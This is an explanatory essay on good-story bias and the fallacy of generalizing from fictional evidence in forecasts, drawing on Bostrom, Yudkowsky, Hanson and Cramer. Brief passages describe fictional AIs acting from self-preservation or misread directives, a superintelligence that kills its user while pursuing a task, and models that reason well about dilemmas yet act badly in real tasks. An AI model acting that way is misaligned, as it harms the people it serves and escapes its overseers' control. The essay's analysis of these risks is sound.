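# Good-story bias and fictional evidence in forecasts of the future

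## What the argument claims and where it came from

Good-story bias is a tendency to overestimate the probability of futures that would make a good story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks* (2002), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson made closely related complaints. Yudkowsky begins his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* by saying that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. When he answers that he tries not to generalize from fictional evidence, some people laugh and others defend the comparison.

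The defence has some merit. Nobody in this conversation thinks that *The Terminator* happened, and a novelist who has spent a year imagining the future has at least thought about it. So if the listener has made a mistake, it is subtler than believing a falsehood. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson each describe a different mistake of this kind.

Bostrom is concerned that stories skew the range of futures people have in mind. Storytellers rarely choose dull endings, so someone who learned about the future from films has seen many robot wars and hardly any sudden, unexplained extinctions, and the robot wars come to seem more realistic. This can distort the sense of what is plausible even in people who would be embarrassed to cite a film. Bostrom's remedy is to move some probability from exciting hypotheses to boring ones.

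Generalizing from fictional evidence means drawing conclusions about the real world from events an author invented. Yudkowsky's example is the person who hears "suppose we build a very smart AI" and asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. This person is treating a scriptwriter's decision as evidence of what happened. A representative set of stories wouldn't fix the error. Even if films covered every possible future in proportion to its probability, nobody would have observed the war in *The Terminator*. Summaries of the essay tend to obscure this point. In one that MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, reproduces, the objection is that the fictional "data set" is unrepresentative, which is closer to Bostrom's point than to Yudkowsky's.

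Hanson's claim is broader and less about the future. Fiction bias is his hypothesis that we also like or expect in life what we like or expect in fiction, even where fiction differs from reality. In *Biases Of Fiction* he went through a manual for writers and listed how fictional characters differ from real people. Characters have simpler motives and fight harder for what they want, and their plans decide events that in reality would depend on chance or large social forces. He thinks people bring these expectations into their own lives. For instance, they feel they ought to voice a grievance in one dramatic conversation, which he considers usually a bad idea, and they think less of themselves for backing away from a confrontation. In the conversation about AI, fiction bias would lead the listener to expect a disaster to have a villain with a motive, even if no particular film came to mind.

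The psychologist Robyn Dawes had already made a stronger claim in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999). He reviewed evidence that people fail to combine probabilistic information into a coherent judgement unless the information comes with a story. Dawes was writing about explanation rather than fiction as such, but the finding would help to account for the taste that Hanson describes.

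The claims also differ in how much evidence they need. Yudkowsky's is mostly a point of logic. Counting an invented event as an observation is an error however rarely people do it, and data are needed only to show how common the error is. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that television, films and novels shape our intuitions about the future, and infers that those intuitions would then lean towards good stories. He says the bias "could be quite powerful" but doesn't claim that anyone has measured it, and he calls the data on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. Most of those data concern personal risks such as car accidents and illness, and he warns against applying them to the fate of humanity. Hanson offers his idea as a hypothesis and supports it with examples.

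A second version of good-story bias appears in the entry *Good-Story Bias* on LessWrong, a rationality discussion forum that Yudkowsky co-founded. The entry, written by forum members, describes the bias as optimizing predictions to sound good as stories, although nature does not optimize for this. Bostrom attributes the bias to the skewed selection of stories an audience absorbs, whereas in the forum's version forecasters skew the predictions themselves. They could do this even if they had not read a novel in years, so giving up science fiction would not necessarily prevent it.

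### Who said what, and when

The oldest of these texts is "Technology Fiction" (1990), a column by John Cramer, a physicist who also writes science fiction. It appeared in *Foresight Update No. 8*, the newsletter of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. Cramer reviewed stories about molecular machines and found "basic incompatibilities between good story telling and accurate prophecy". He concluded that the real nanotechnology revolution probably wouldn't make a good story, so readers shouldn't expect science fiction to predict it. Stanley Schmidt likewise wrote in *One Crystal Ball, Slightly Used* (1999), an editorial for the magazine *Analog*, that predicting the future is not science fiction writers' job. The critics therefore object less to the writers than to how readers use their books.

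Bostrom finished the first version of his paper in 2001, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in 2002. Good-story bias takes up one paragraph of a long survey of the ways humanity might end.

Yudkowsky's essay went online on 16 October 2007, but his contribution may date from 2003. The LessWrong entry on the fallacy traces the phrase to a talk he gave that year, although the revision history shows that another editor added this detail only in November 2021. The talk was probably "Predicting The Future", a keynote address he gave in February 2003.

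Hanson was writing about the subject before Yudkowsky's essay came out. The two were the main contributors to the group blog Overcoming Bias, which started in November 2006. According to the list of posts in LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson's "Biases of Science Fiction" dates from 2 December 2006, more than ten months before the essay. His *Overcoming Fiction*, on the tricks storytellers use to steer an audience's conclusions, existed by 2 April 2007, when the blog post *not just for fiction* (2007) quoted it. *Biases Of Fiction* came later, but had appeared by December 2012, when the weblog post *link roundup 6* (2012) carried an extract.

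These writers read each other's work. Hanson's first post on the subject quotes Cramer's column, and Yudkowsky's essay quotes Bostrom's passage about the kind of extinction film that nobody makes. Bostrom posted on Overcoming Bias in its first week, and Hanson thanks Yudkowsky for pointing him to the writers' manual. Their agreement is some evidence for the argument, but much less than three independent discoveries would be.

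### Belief, selection and evidence

A robot war will happen once or not at all, so the claim that people overestimate its probability needs a definition of probability that applies to single events. Bostrom uses subjective probability, the degree of belief a person should have given what they know. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk in the subjective sense because the people who had to decide couldn't rule it out. Whether a degree of belief is reasonable therefore doesn't depend on what later happens. If the events in a film happened to come true, that wouldn't vindicate someone who had expected them because of the film.

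Degrees of belief should move when evidence arrives, and the likelihood ratio measures how far. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes's theorem, is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain company will soon go bankrupt. That is odds of 1 to 4. She then hears that its finance director has resigned. If finance directors resign three times as often from failing companies as from healthy ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 4, and the probability rises to about 43%. If they resign equally often from both, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 20%, however striking the news felt. In an interview with the journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains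 and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky put the general principle strictly: anyone who arrives at a well-calibrated belief of 99% must have had some combination of good starting beliefs and strong evidence. (A person is well calibrated if things she calls 99% likely happen about 99 times in 100.)

The value of a film about a robot war as evidence depends on how much more likely a studio would be to make it in a world heading for such a war than in a world that isn't. Someone who generalizes from the film has in effect assumed, without considering the question, that the ratio of those two probabilities is well away from 1.

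A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the process that determines which cases we see favours some kinds over others. Bostrom's paper gives an example unrelated to stories. Life on Earth has survived every natural disaster so far, which makes it look hardy. But even if disasters sterilized nearly all planets like ours, anyone able to think about the question would be living on one of the exceptions. Our survival so far is therefore poor evidence that we will continue to survive.

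Stories can badly distort a reader's estimate of how likely an event is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quiet endings to civilization are nine times as probable as dramatic ones, and that writers are a hundred times as likely to use any given dramatic ending as any given quiet one. Fiction would then contain about 100 dramatic endings for every 9 quiet ones. A reader who treated it as a fair sample would put the probability of a dramatic ending at 92%, when the right answer is 10%. This can happen even if every book is plausible. The reader cannot work out the size of the error from the books alone, because it depends on the endings nobody wrote about.

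In an early post on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom defined a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes beliefs in one direction. His term "good-story bias" fits this definition, because selection effects push beliefs towards drama. Generalizing from fictional evidence doesn't quite fit, since the direction depends on the film. *The Terminator* makes people too frightened of AI, and a film about a lovable robot could make the same people too relaxed about it.

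### Digital minds

Futures with digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware, are a particularly hard test of these claims. Engineers might build such a mind from scratch or copy one from a particular person's brain. To copy one, they would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each part responds to the signals it receives, and run the whole model on a computer. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave as that person would, with the same memories, skills and temperament. The result is called an emulation, or "em" in Hanson's shorthand, and older writing often calls the procedure uploading. Nobody has done this to a human being. The two routes lead to different expectations because an emulation would start out with human psychology, while a mind built from scratch might have very little of it.

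An emulation would be, among other things, a file that its owner could save, pause, or load onto a second machine. Loading it twice would give two minds that remembered the same childhood, and they would diverge from then on as their experiences did. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years. Copying a trained emulation would take only as long as moving the data, though running the copy would mean paying for another computer. From this one feature, people have concluded that such minds would copy themselves without limit, that their numbers would explode, and that whoever controlled the hardware would exploit them.

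Digital minds appear in both serious argument and entertainment, sometimes in much the same form. In his paper, Bostrom considers whether future civilizations might run large numbers of emulated human-like minds as simulations of their ancestors, and he notes that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. The novelist Greg Bear, looking back on his own predictions, points out that in *Eon* personalities upload into and download from a "City Memory". A reader who finds the idea of uploading familiar may have got it from either kind of source and may not remember which.

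Experience provides almost no check on fictional ideas about an unprecedented future. Someone who gets a false idea of epidemics from a film can check it against medical records, historical accounts and perhaps her own experience of illness. Bostrom similarly says that people learned to handle ordinary dangers such as fires, wars and diseases through repeated trial and error. But no society of copyable minds has ever existed, so there are no statistics, memoirs or witnesses to check a film about one against.

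Scholarship has filled little of the gap. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson wrote that academic discussion of the non-immediate future seemed almost non-existent, and that most discussion of it took place in science fiction. He thought academics avoid the subject because it is very hard to say anything rigorous about it and they don't want to be confused with wishful thinkers. In *Alas Amateur Futurism*, Hanson (2006) complained that even journalists looking for non-fiction turn to famous scientists and public intellectuals over people who specialize in the future. This is less true now than when he wrote it, partly because of his own work on ems, but a typical reader is still far more likely to have seen a film about a digital mind than to have read an economic analysis of one.

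If stories distort expectations anywhere, they should do so in forecasts of the future, where there is little direct evidence. But the same lack of evidence makes the distortion hard to prove. Nobody can point to a real society of brain emulations to show that the films got it wrong, and an expectation can resemble a film and still be correct. To argue that the expectation is a product of fiction, one has to know what storytellers tend to leave out.

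## How storytelling selects which futures are told

Films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct, without warning and without another civilization taking over, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom thinks this ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes drive off an army of monsters or robot warriors. If fiction shapes our sense of what is realistic, a future we have often seen in stories will feel real, while one we have never seen can seem too far-fetched to take seriously. Bostrom therefore suggests that we believe boring hypotheses somewhat more and dramatic ones somewhat less.

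The argument depends mostly on the influence of fiction, which Bostrom only supposes. The studies of risk perception he reviews give it mixed support. Many people believe that the public overestimates heavily publicized risks such as plane crashes and murders, which is roughly what a taste for drama would produce. But most people think they are less likely than others to fall victim to common risks, and a 2001 study found the available data consistent with the public estimating risks rationally. Experiments on readers of fiction test fiction's influence more directly.

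If Bostrom's argument is right, correcting for good-story bias may make a person more worried overall. He was ranking existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He says the correction would shift probability towards the risks that are hardest to turn into a story that sells, and might also raise the total probability of existential disaster. He doesn't explain the second effect there, but elsewhere in the paper he notes a bias towards happy endings. If somebody nearly always survives in stories, audiences will underrate the chance that nobody does. So good-story bias isn't a general reason to dismiss a danger because it sounds like science fiction. Bostrom considers it extremely unlikely that roughly human-level robots will exterminate us in a conventional war, an idea he calls common in the mass media, but he ranks a badly programmed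 superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out.

### What a plot requires

Bostrom gives only one example of a future that storytellers avoid. Cramer's article for the Foresight Institute describes five requirements of storytelling, each of which rules out a different kind of future.

A good story needs conflict and tension. This excludes futures in which people deal with a problem before it hurts anyone, and it also excludes Bostrom's sudden extinction, in which nobody gets to struggle. In *This is the End* (2024), van Krieken and Das sort deaths in films by their place in the plot. A death can set the story going, fall in the middle as both effect and cause, or close the story as the result of what came before. Extinction without warning doesn't fit anywhere in this scheme, because nothing the characters did leads up to it and nobody is left for anything to happen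 to afterwards. In the 60 popular drama and action films that van Krieken and Das analysed, the main death-related event tended to come at the end, and most of the deaths involved violent attacks. (They found the films by searching for the keyword "death", so the sample can't show how often films deal with death at all.)

A technology that can do almost anything spoils the suspense, because the heroes could use it to get out of any trouble, so writers limit it. In Jeffrey Carver's *From a Changeling Star*, for example, one faction possesses nanotechnology in secret, as a kind of magic, and it has not affected the wider civilization. This leaves out the future Cramer expected, in which the technology changes every part of everyday life.

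Readers also have to recognize the world of a story. Cramer observed that most science fiction extrapolates from the present or the past and makes few radical changes, so that nobody gets lost. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), a paper on running behavioural experiments about future technologies, says that writers may gravitate towards game-changing technologies because of their "narrative potential", while experimenters may prefer changes of moderate size. Its example is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which flying, supersonic self-driving cars bring about the collapse of nation states. Both observations can be true if writers tend to choose one enormous change and keep much of the rest familiar. Readers would then see too few futures with many radical changes at once, or with none.

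A novelist can develop only a small group of characters, whereas most real revolutions, Cramer says, have thousands of key players. He discusses Leo Frankowski's *Copernick's Rebellion*, in which two clever and lucky men bring about a whole biotechnological revolution. Such stories leave out the future that large numbers of scientists and engineers produce on many fronts, partly cooperating and partly competing, with no single person able to start or stop it.

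Finally, Cramer argues that characters can't be much cleverer than their author. An author can assert that a character is a genius but can't show thoughts the author can't have. Vernor Vinge avoided this problem in *Marooned in Realtime* by keeping his characters in suspended animation while technology accelerates beyond human understanding and the rest of humanity vanishes. They wake up to a murder mystery. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), the tiny super-intelligent creatures end up behind an impenetrable shield. Readers therefore get few detailed accounts of a world run by minds much smarter than ours. When stories do show such minds directly, they are likely to be close enough to our level for a human to outwit them.

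The rules in Hanson's *Biases Of Fiction* concern people more than technology. The writing manual he quotes describes a student, Wally, whose characters were dull because he had taken them straight from real life. His teacher advised him to exaggerate a character until he is "practically a monster". If fictional leaders always have outsized ambition, loyalty or cruelty, readers will see few futures in which moderately decent and moderately careless officials make the important decisions.

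Storytellers prefer clear motives, and plans over chance, so they tend to leave out futures that nobody intended, such as a war started by a faulty sensor or a slow decline caused by millions of individually sensible choices.

Some numerical evidence supports this. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used a language model to tag the reasons why AIs and robots made problematic decisions, drawing on 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction. The most common reason was misinterpretation of directives (14.8%), followed by utilitarian calculation (14.6%) and conflicting goals (11.9%). Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%, though someone who knew only the most famous films might have expected it to come first. Emergent behaviour accounted for only 0.4%. The figures are rough, and the share for emergent behaviour may be too low because a language model asked for a reason tends to supply an intelligible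 one.

Characters also have to fight back, since the manual warns that a passive protagonist can wreck a story from the start. Readers therefore rarely see futures in which people grumble, adapt and settle for a slightly better deal. This matters for expectations about digital minds, because a revolt makes a much better plot than a wage negotiation. Hanson adds that stories reward good people more often than life does, so careful and honest characters rarely lose out for no particular reason.

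His evidence comes from one teacher of professional writing, and many serious novels break these rules. The rules are better evidence of what sells than of what writers produce in general.

### How large a correction?

Hanson proposes a simple way to use such a list, by finding out how fiction departs from reality and then moving estimates in the other direction. He gives the example of teen comedies, in which parents and teachers are clueless and sexually repressed but ready to help on request. Teenagers should conclude that real parents and teachers know more, are more sexually satisfied and are less available than they had assumed. People also imitate fictional heroes, so life may already have moved part of the way towards fiction. This complicates the correction, but a bigger difficulty is knowing how far to move the estimates.

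Take a reader who has met 20 stories about future A and 1 about future B. Suppose that writers take up futures in proportion to their probability, except that they also like drama. Call A's dramatic advantage the number of times likelier they would be to write about A than about B if the two were equally probable. Then:

corrected odds of A against B = (stories about A ÷ stories about B) ÷ dramatic advantage of A

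If A and B are the only possibilities, the invented numbers work out like this:

| Dramatic advantage of A | Corrected odds | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no preference for drama) | 20 to 1 for A | 95% |
| 10 | 2 to 1 for A | 67% |
| 20 | even | 50% |
| 100 | 5 to 1 for B | 17% |

The correction either weakens the reader's belief in A or reverses it, depending on the size of A's dramatic advantage, which she can't learn from her bookshelf. The counts are also fragile. If she had read one more story about B, the odds of A in every row would halve. If 15 of her 20 stories about A imitate one of the other five, she has only five independent choices of A to count. And if she had read no stories about B, the formula would make A infinitely more probable for any finite dramatic advantage. Bostrom's example of sudden extinction comes close to this case.

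The formula also assumes that writers care about probability, and many may not. According to Scientific American's *Shamans of Small*, the question at the heart of science fiction is "What if...?", and it would be a mistake to think that serious prediction is its central role. If writers ignore probability altogether, the ratio of 20 to 1 measures only A's dramatic advantage and is no evidence about which future is likelier. The reader should then set aside all 21 stories and judge from whatever else she knows. If that evidence points to A, she should still expect A.

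In between, the correction becomes unstable. Suppose writers respond only weakly to probability, so that a future four times as probable attracts just twice as many stories. A dramatic advantage of 10 then implies odds of 4 to 1 for A, while an advantage of 100 implies odds of 25 to 1 for B. The less writers respond to probability, the more a mistake about their taste for drama changes the estimated odds.

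Researchers can measure a dramatic advantage for causes of death because they know the true frequencies. Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film*, compared more than 68,000 film deaths from a fan-edited wiki with American deaths in 2021. Heart disease caused about 20% of the real deaths but only about 1% of those in films. They found 1,250 film deaths from accidents and 648 from heart disease, or nearly 2 to 1, whereas in reality heart disease killed about three times as many people as accidents did. Solving the formula for the advantage gives accidents about 6 over heart disease. The same calculation for suicide gives about 53.

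Both figures are rough, because the wiki's contributors may have skipped quieter deaths and a keyword search sorted the entries by cause. But the difference between them is large enough to change whether a reader should favour A or B. With an advantage of 6, someone who has read 20 stories about A should still favour A by more than 3 to 1, but with an advantage of 53, she should favour B by more than 2 to 1. Both figures come from the same films, so a reader can't learn a single correction for fiction from familiar subjects and then apply it to the future.

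### Dull futures and dramatic history

It is tempting to shorten Bostrom's advice to "the boring outcome is the likely one", but this doesn't follow, and his own ranking doesn't bear it out. One of the purest cases of extinction without warning would be a particle accelerator experiment that destabilized the vacuum and sent out a bubble of destruction at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming. Bostrom says this seems impossible according to current physics, and he puts physics disasters eighth on his list. First place goes to the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, perhaps by a single malicious person, and he considers accidental misuse a smaller concern. In this case he thinks the version with a villain is more probable. (He does give third place to another ending that would be hard to film, in which we are living in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down.)

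Some real events also have excellent plots. Bostrom's paper suggests stepping up counter-terrorism, and according to a note, he wrote this before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In those attacks, a small group with a clear motive carried out an elaborate plan against famous buildings. A security official who had judged such an attack less likely because it sounded like a film would have made a terrible mistake.

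Cramer counts it against science fiction writers that stories set after a global nuclear war were hugely popular, yet no such war had occurred. But President Kennedy reportedly once put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even". If that estimate was reasonable at the time, readers who took the stories seriously weren't far wrong about the danger, and they weren't proved wrong just because the war never came.

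In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky warns against treating history as mere story, which he calls the inverse of being swayed by fiction. People watch invented events on film but read about real ones, so the real ones may move them less than they should. Discounting everything that resembles a film would make this worse, because it would mean throwing out real precedents along with invented ones. Discounting makes sense only for the part of a belief that came from stories. A film about a dramatic hypothesis doesn't weaken any support the hypothesis has from historical precedents or a well-understood mechanism.

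A forecaster could also correct twice for good-story bias. Bostrom wonders whether biases in risk perception fade once researchers have publicized them and the public has learned from the research. Many people already dismiss robot uprisings as science fiction. If they have already lowered their estimate because the idea resembles a film, lowering it again would make it too low.

### Judging what is boring in advance

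To follow Bostrom's advice, a reader has to judge which futures are boring before she knows which ones will happen. Hindsight makes this look easier than it is. Cramer thought that no science fiction story had accurately predicted such recent events as junk bonds and the fall of the Iron Curtain. Junk bonds sound like a dull subject that writers would naturally miss, yet the corporate takeovers of the 1980s soon became the subject of a Hollywood film, *Wall Street*. Writers also missed the fall of the Iron Curtain, even though it sounds like the climax of a thriller. Once something has happened, a writer knows who the central figures were and where the turning points came, and can cut everything else, but the same material may look shapeless beforehand.

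A forecaster cannot assume that an ending is undramatic because she has never seen anyone make a good story of it. Bostrom names two exceptions to the happy ending, Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, both about nuclear annihilation. A publisher in 1950 might well have thought that neither plot would sell, but Kubrick made his a comedy, and Shute wrote about people waiting for the fallout to reach them. Neither work shows extinction without warning, which is Bostrom's example of an ending that stories leave out, so neither is a counterexample to it.

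The lists from Cramer and Hanson help because a reader can apply them before the outcome is known, checking whether a forecast has a villain, a small cast, a struggle and a world much like her own. But the result may depend on which features of the forecast she notices. Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. There is no war and no malice, so by some of the criteria this is a boring future. It is also a neat fable about a wish granted too literally, and *SciFi-Benchmark* found that misinterpreted directives were the most common failure in fiction. Applying Bostrom's rule could therefore lead her to either raise or lower her estimate.

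*SciFi-Benchmark* concludes that this plot device doesn't match modern AI, on the grounds that current models understand human intentions in its tests. These tests are weak evidence, since a model can answer sensibly about a fictional dilemma and still behave badly when carrying out a real task.

In a fairer test, someone other than the forecaster would judge which events are boring. Screenwriters could rate the dramatic appeal of several hundred possible events before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could then check whether forecasters had overestimated the probability of the highest-rated events. This would take a few years for elections, mergers and epidemics, but the results for a society of digital minds would arrive too late to help anyone forecast it.

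## Whether a story can count as evidence

Yudkowsky thinks readers would be wrong to treat novels as data even if they could correct exactly for writers' love of drama. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he gives several reasons but doesn't separate them, and some are much better than others.

### One line through the future

A forecaster can spread her belief over many outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium Space Sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%, and one of several possibilities too minor to list with the remaining 5%. Characters can be ignorant, Yudkowsky says, but the author can't say "I don't know". She has to decide every detail, down to the colour of someone's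 earrings, and each one makes the whole story less probable, even if it makes the story more convincing.

One commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky's blog posts rarely contain probability distributions either. This is fair, and it is also true of most history and journalism. But an essayist can write "probably" or leave a question open, which a novelist can seldom do without spoiling the book. (Another commenter pointed to an exception, "A Medieval Romance", which Mark Twain breaks off at the crisis because he can't see how to get his hero out of it.) So fiction is a bad format for expressing uncertainty, but that doesn't make its contents worthless.

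Many single storylines can even be informative when taken together. A third commenter pointed out that Go programs could judge a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Each game follows one definite course, as a novel does, but together the games approximate the odds. This works because the programmers know the rules of Go. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for the future, and the commenter didn't think science fiction novels were a good sample of possible futures. Leaving plots to chance wouldn't help either. When someone described trying to write a story with the rules of a role-playing game, Yudkowsky replied that a stock market analyst has to be able to say "60% up, 40% down". An analyst who rolls a die and announces that the market will fall hides those odds, even if the die reflects them accurately.

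### Finding the hypothesis

Yudkowsky calls the yes-or-no question "Will AIs put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*?" a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so 2 bits pick out one possibility from 4, 10 bits pick out one from 1,024, and 100 bits pick out one from about 10³⁰. If all 10³⁰ possibilities were equally likely initially, 98 bits of evidence would leave about four candidates with a 25% chance each, and two more bits would identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed before anyone has reason to ask about capsules in particular.

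Someone who begins with the film hasn't considered what she knows, what she can't predict or which questions matter most. If she then lowers her estimate from "likely" to "maybe one chance in ten", she may feel cautious, but she still has no reason to put it anywhere near that high.

Yudkowsky doesn't derive the number 100, and the right number depends on how much detail the proposition contains. "AI will do serious harm" covers a wide range of futures, so it takes few bits to pick out. A future with capsules, human bodies as a power supply and a simulated city takes many more. A listener who thinks of *The Matrix* may be right to take the broad worry seriously but wrong to give the capsules any weight.

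The scriptwriters didn't choose the capsules at random, however. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky, one reader argued that a hypothesis somebody has thought of is more likely to be true than one nobody has, because the person probably did some reasoning to reach it. Suppose, generously, that the scriptwriters' reasoning made capsules a thousand times as probable as a typical possibility. That is about 10 bits of evidence, and the listener would still need another 88 before the question was worth asking.

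### Borrowed questions and imaginary history

Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Either way, the person who chose the two options has done much to decide the outcome. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* will imagine robot armies and a long struggle, and ask who wins. She is less likely to ask how many kinds of mind engineers could build, how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions, or whether anyone can predict the behaviour of something cleverer than we are.

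This is a good reason not to open a discussion with a film, but it has little to do with whether the film is true. Opening a discussion of pandemics with the Black Death would also steer it, even though the Black Death happened. A fictional comparison can also lead people to dismiss an argument or to consider a new question. One commenter on the essay had given a talk about self-replicating machines that might roam the galaxy killing civilizations, like the "berserkers" in Fred Saberhagen's novels. Some of his listeners didn't take the danger very seriously, and he suspected that people dismiss a whole argument as science fiction once it contains a reference to science fiction. Another commenter said that the television series *Battlestar Galactica* had changed his views on the rights of intelligent machines and left him asking whether anyone should be able to destroy a robot without a trial.

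Yudkowsky also thinks some people who had seen the *Terminator* films reason as if the nuclear war in the story had happened on another planet much like Earth. To him, they might as well ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri?" Such a war would be excellent evidence if it had really happened. Viewers can't have taken the films as prophecy, since they didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the story.

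Yudkowsky suggests that the mind forms categories from films just as it does from animals. Someone who has seen three zebras knows roughly what to expect of a fourth. In the same way, someone who has seen three Borg, the half-machine people of *Star Trek*, expects anyone with a brain-computer interface to be cold and to walk with heavy mechanical steps. Yudkowsky calls this forming a racial stereotype on "literally zero evidence".

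He is guessing at other people's thoughts, partly from their tone of voice. Someone who mentions *The Terminator* may only mean "couldn't the machine decide that we are a threat?" and be using the film to save time. Pointing out that the scriptwriter put in a war because the film needed one can show whether they were relying on the film as a precedent, since only someone who had a mechanism in mind will still have something to defend. Experiments would be needed to find out how many viewers treat the film as a precedent.

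### What an author's choice is worth

Yudkowsky once caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think brain-computer interfaces would increase intelligence much, since Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced time traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. He then realized that Tunç, a fictional character, had never had any hardware. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with Vinge's own forecast.

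Years later a commenter on the essay defended the indignant reply. The question had been what Vinge thought, so the details of his book were relevant. If Vinge made Tunç weak by crippling him, then Tunç's weakness is poor evidence that Vinge expected little from working interfaces. The commenter is right, and Yudkowsky leaves room for this when he says that an authorial choice deserves "an appropriate weight of evidence". Vinge had opinions about technology, so a fictional character he invented can be weak evidence of his forecast, and his forecast can be evidence about the future.

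The testimony is weak because authors have other reasons for what they write. If characters can't be much cleverer than their author, as Cramer says, Vinge had a motive to weaken Tunç whatever he expected from interfaces. Some authors say they aren't forecasting. In a passage quoted in *learning things from fictions* (2009), Ursula Le Guin explains that the androgynous people in *The Left Hand of Darkness* don't mean she expects us all to be androgynous in a millennium: "I am not predicting, or prescribing. I am describing." If she would have written the same book whatever she expected, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

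For an author like Vinge it might be slightly above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that interfaces will add little to intelligence. She regards Vinge as a decent judge, with a 60% chance of expecting little if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. She also thinks that he would write an unimpressive Tunç 90% of the time if he expected little, and 75% of the time if he expected a lot, because he needs characters that readers can follow. Then:

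chance of an unimpressive Tunç if the claim is true = (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.75) = 0.84

chance of an unimpressive Tunç if the claim is false = (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.75) = 0.795

likelihood ratio = 0.84 ÷ 0.795 ≈ 1.06

The novel should move her from 50% to about 51%. If Vinge told her that he expected little, the ratio would be 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2, and she should move to 67%. So if she wants to know what an author expects, she should look for a direct statement. Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium sponsored by NASA, is a much better guide to his views than Tunç's missing hardware, because in it he forecast that within thirty years we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence.

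Many weak testimonies can add up. If ten authors of the same kind independently made the same choice, the combined ratio would be about 1.7 and the reader should move to 63%. But as another commenter observed, science fiction draws largely on other science fiction. If nine of the authors copied the tenth, the reader should stay at 51%.

### Ideas without evidence

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, accepts that fiction provides little evidence but thinks it can provide insight. His example is another Vinge novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he says gave him ideas that have greatly influenced his life. People can use insight, he says, because they overlook things, whereas a perfect reasoner would already have worked out every consequence of what she knew. One main form of insight, he says, is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given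 a non-negligible probability all along.

Suppose a forecaster has divided all her probability among three possible futures. A novel makes her notice a fourth, and on reflection she thinks it should have had 10% from the start. The other three now total 90%. Her forecast has changed although she has observed nothing new. But the 10% has to come from her own reflection. If she bases it on how vividly the novelist described the fourth future, she is generalizing from fictional evidence.

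Some replies to Wei Dai suggest that people can learn to take an idea from a story without believing its plot. One reader got his first idea of a machine that efficiently pursues a goal from the T-1000, the killer robot in *Terminator 2*. He also saw that the plot didn't fit the idea, since a real T-1000 would have killed the boy it was hunting as soon as it had a clear view of him, or its masters could have sent a nuclear bomb instead. But another reader, who felt at the time that *1984* had given him an amazingly useful perspective, later decided that it had made him too paranoid.

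A third reader objected that in a sane world people would get such hypotheses by asking what could happen, without first asking what would entertain an audience. The person he was answering agreed, but said that most of them would never have come across certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies. Both points seem right. Fiction can be a useful source of hypotheses when scholars have neglected a subject, and it becomes less useful as they study it more.

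People also use fiction as shorthand. Asking "Have you seen *The Matrix*?" is quicker than explaining that we might be living in a simulated world. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared this to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its information. The listener fills the gaps with details from the film, such as the war and the capsules. The commenter still thought the method was very efficient, but said he had underestimated how much noise it adds. Someone else suggested asking the listener to think about *The Matrix* for five minutes and remove the ridiculous parts, though this works only if the listener can tell which parts are ridiculous.

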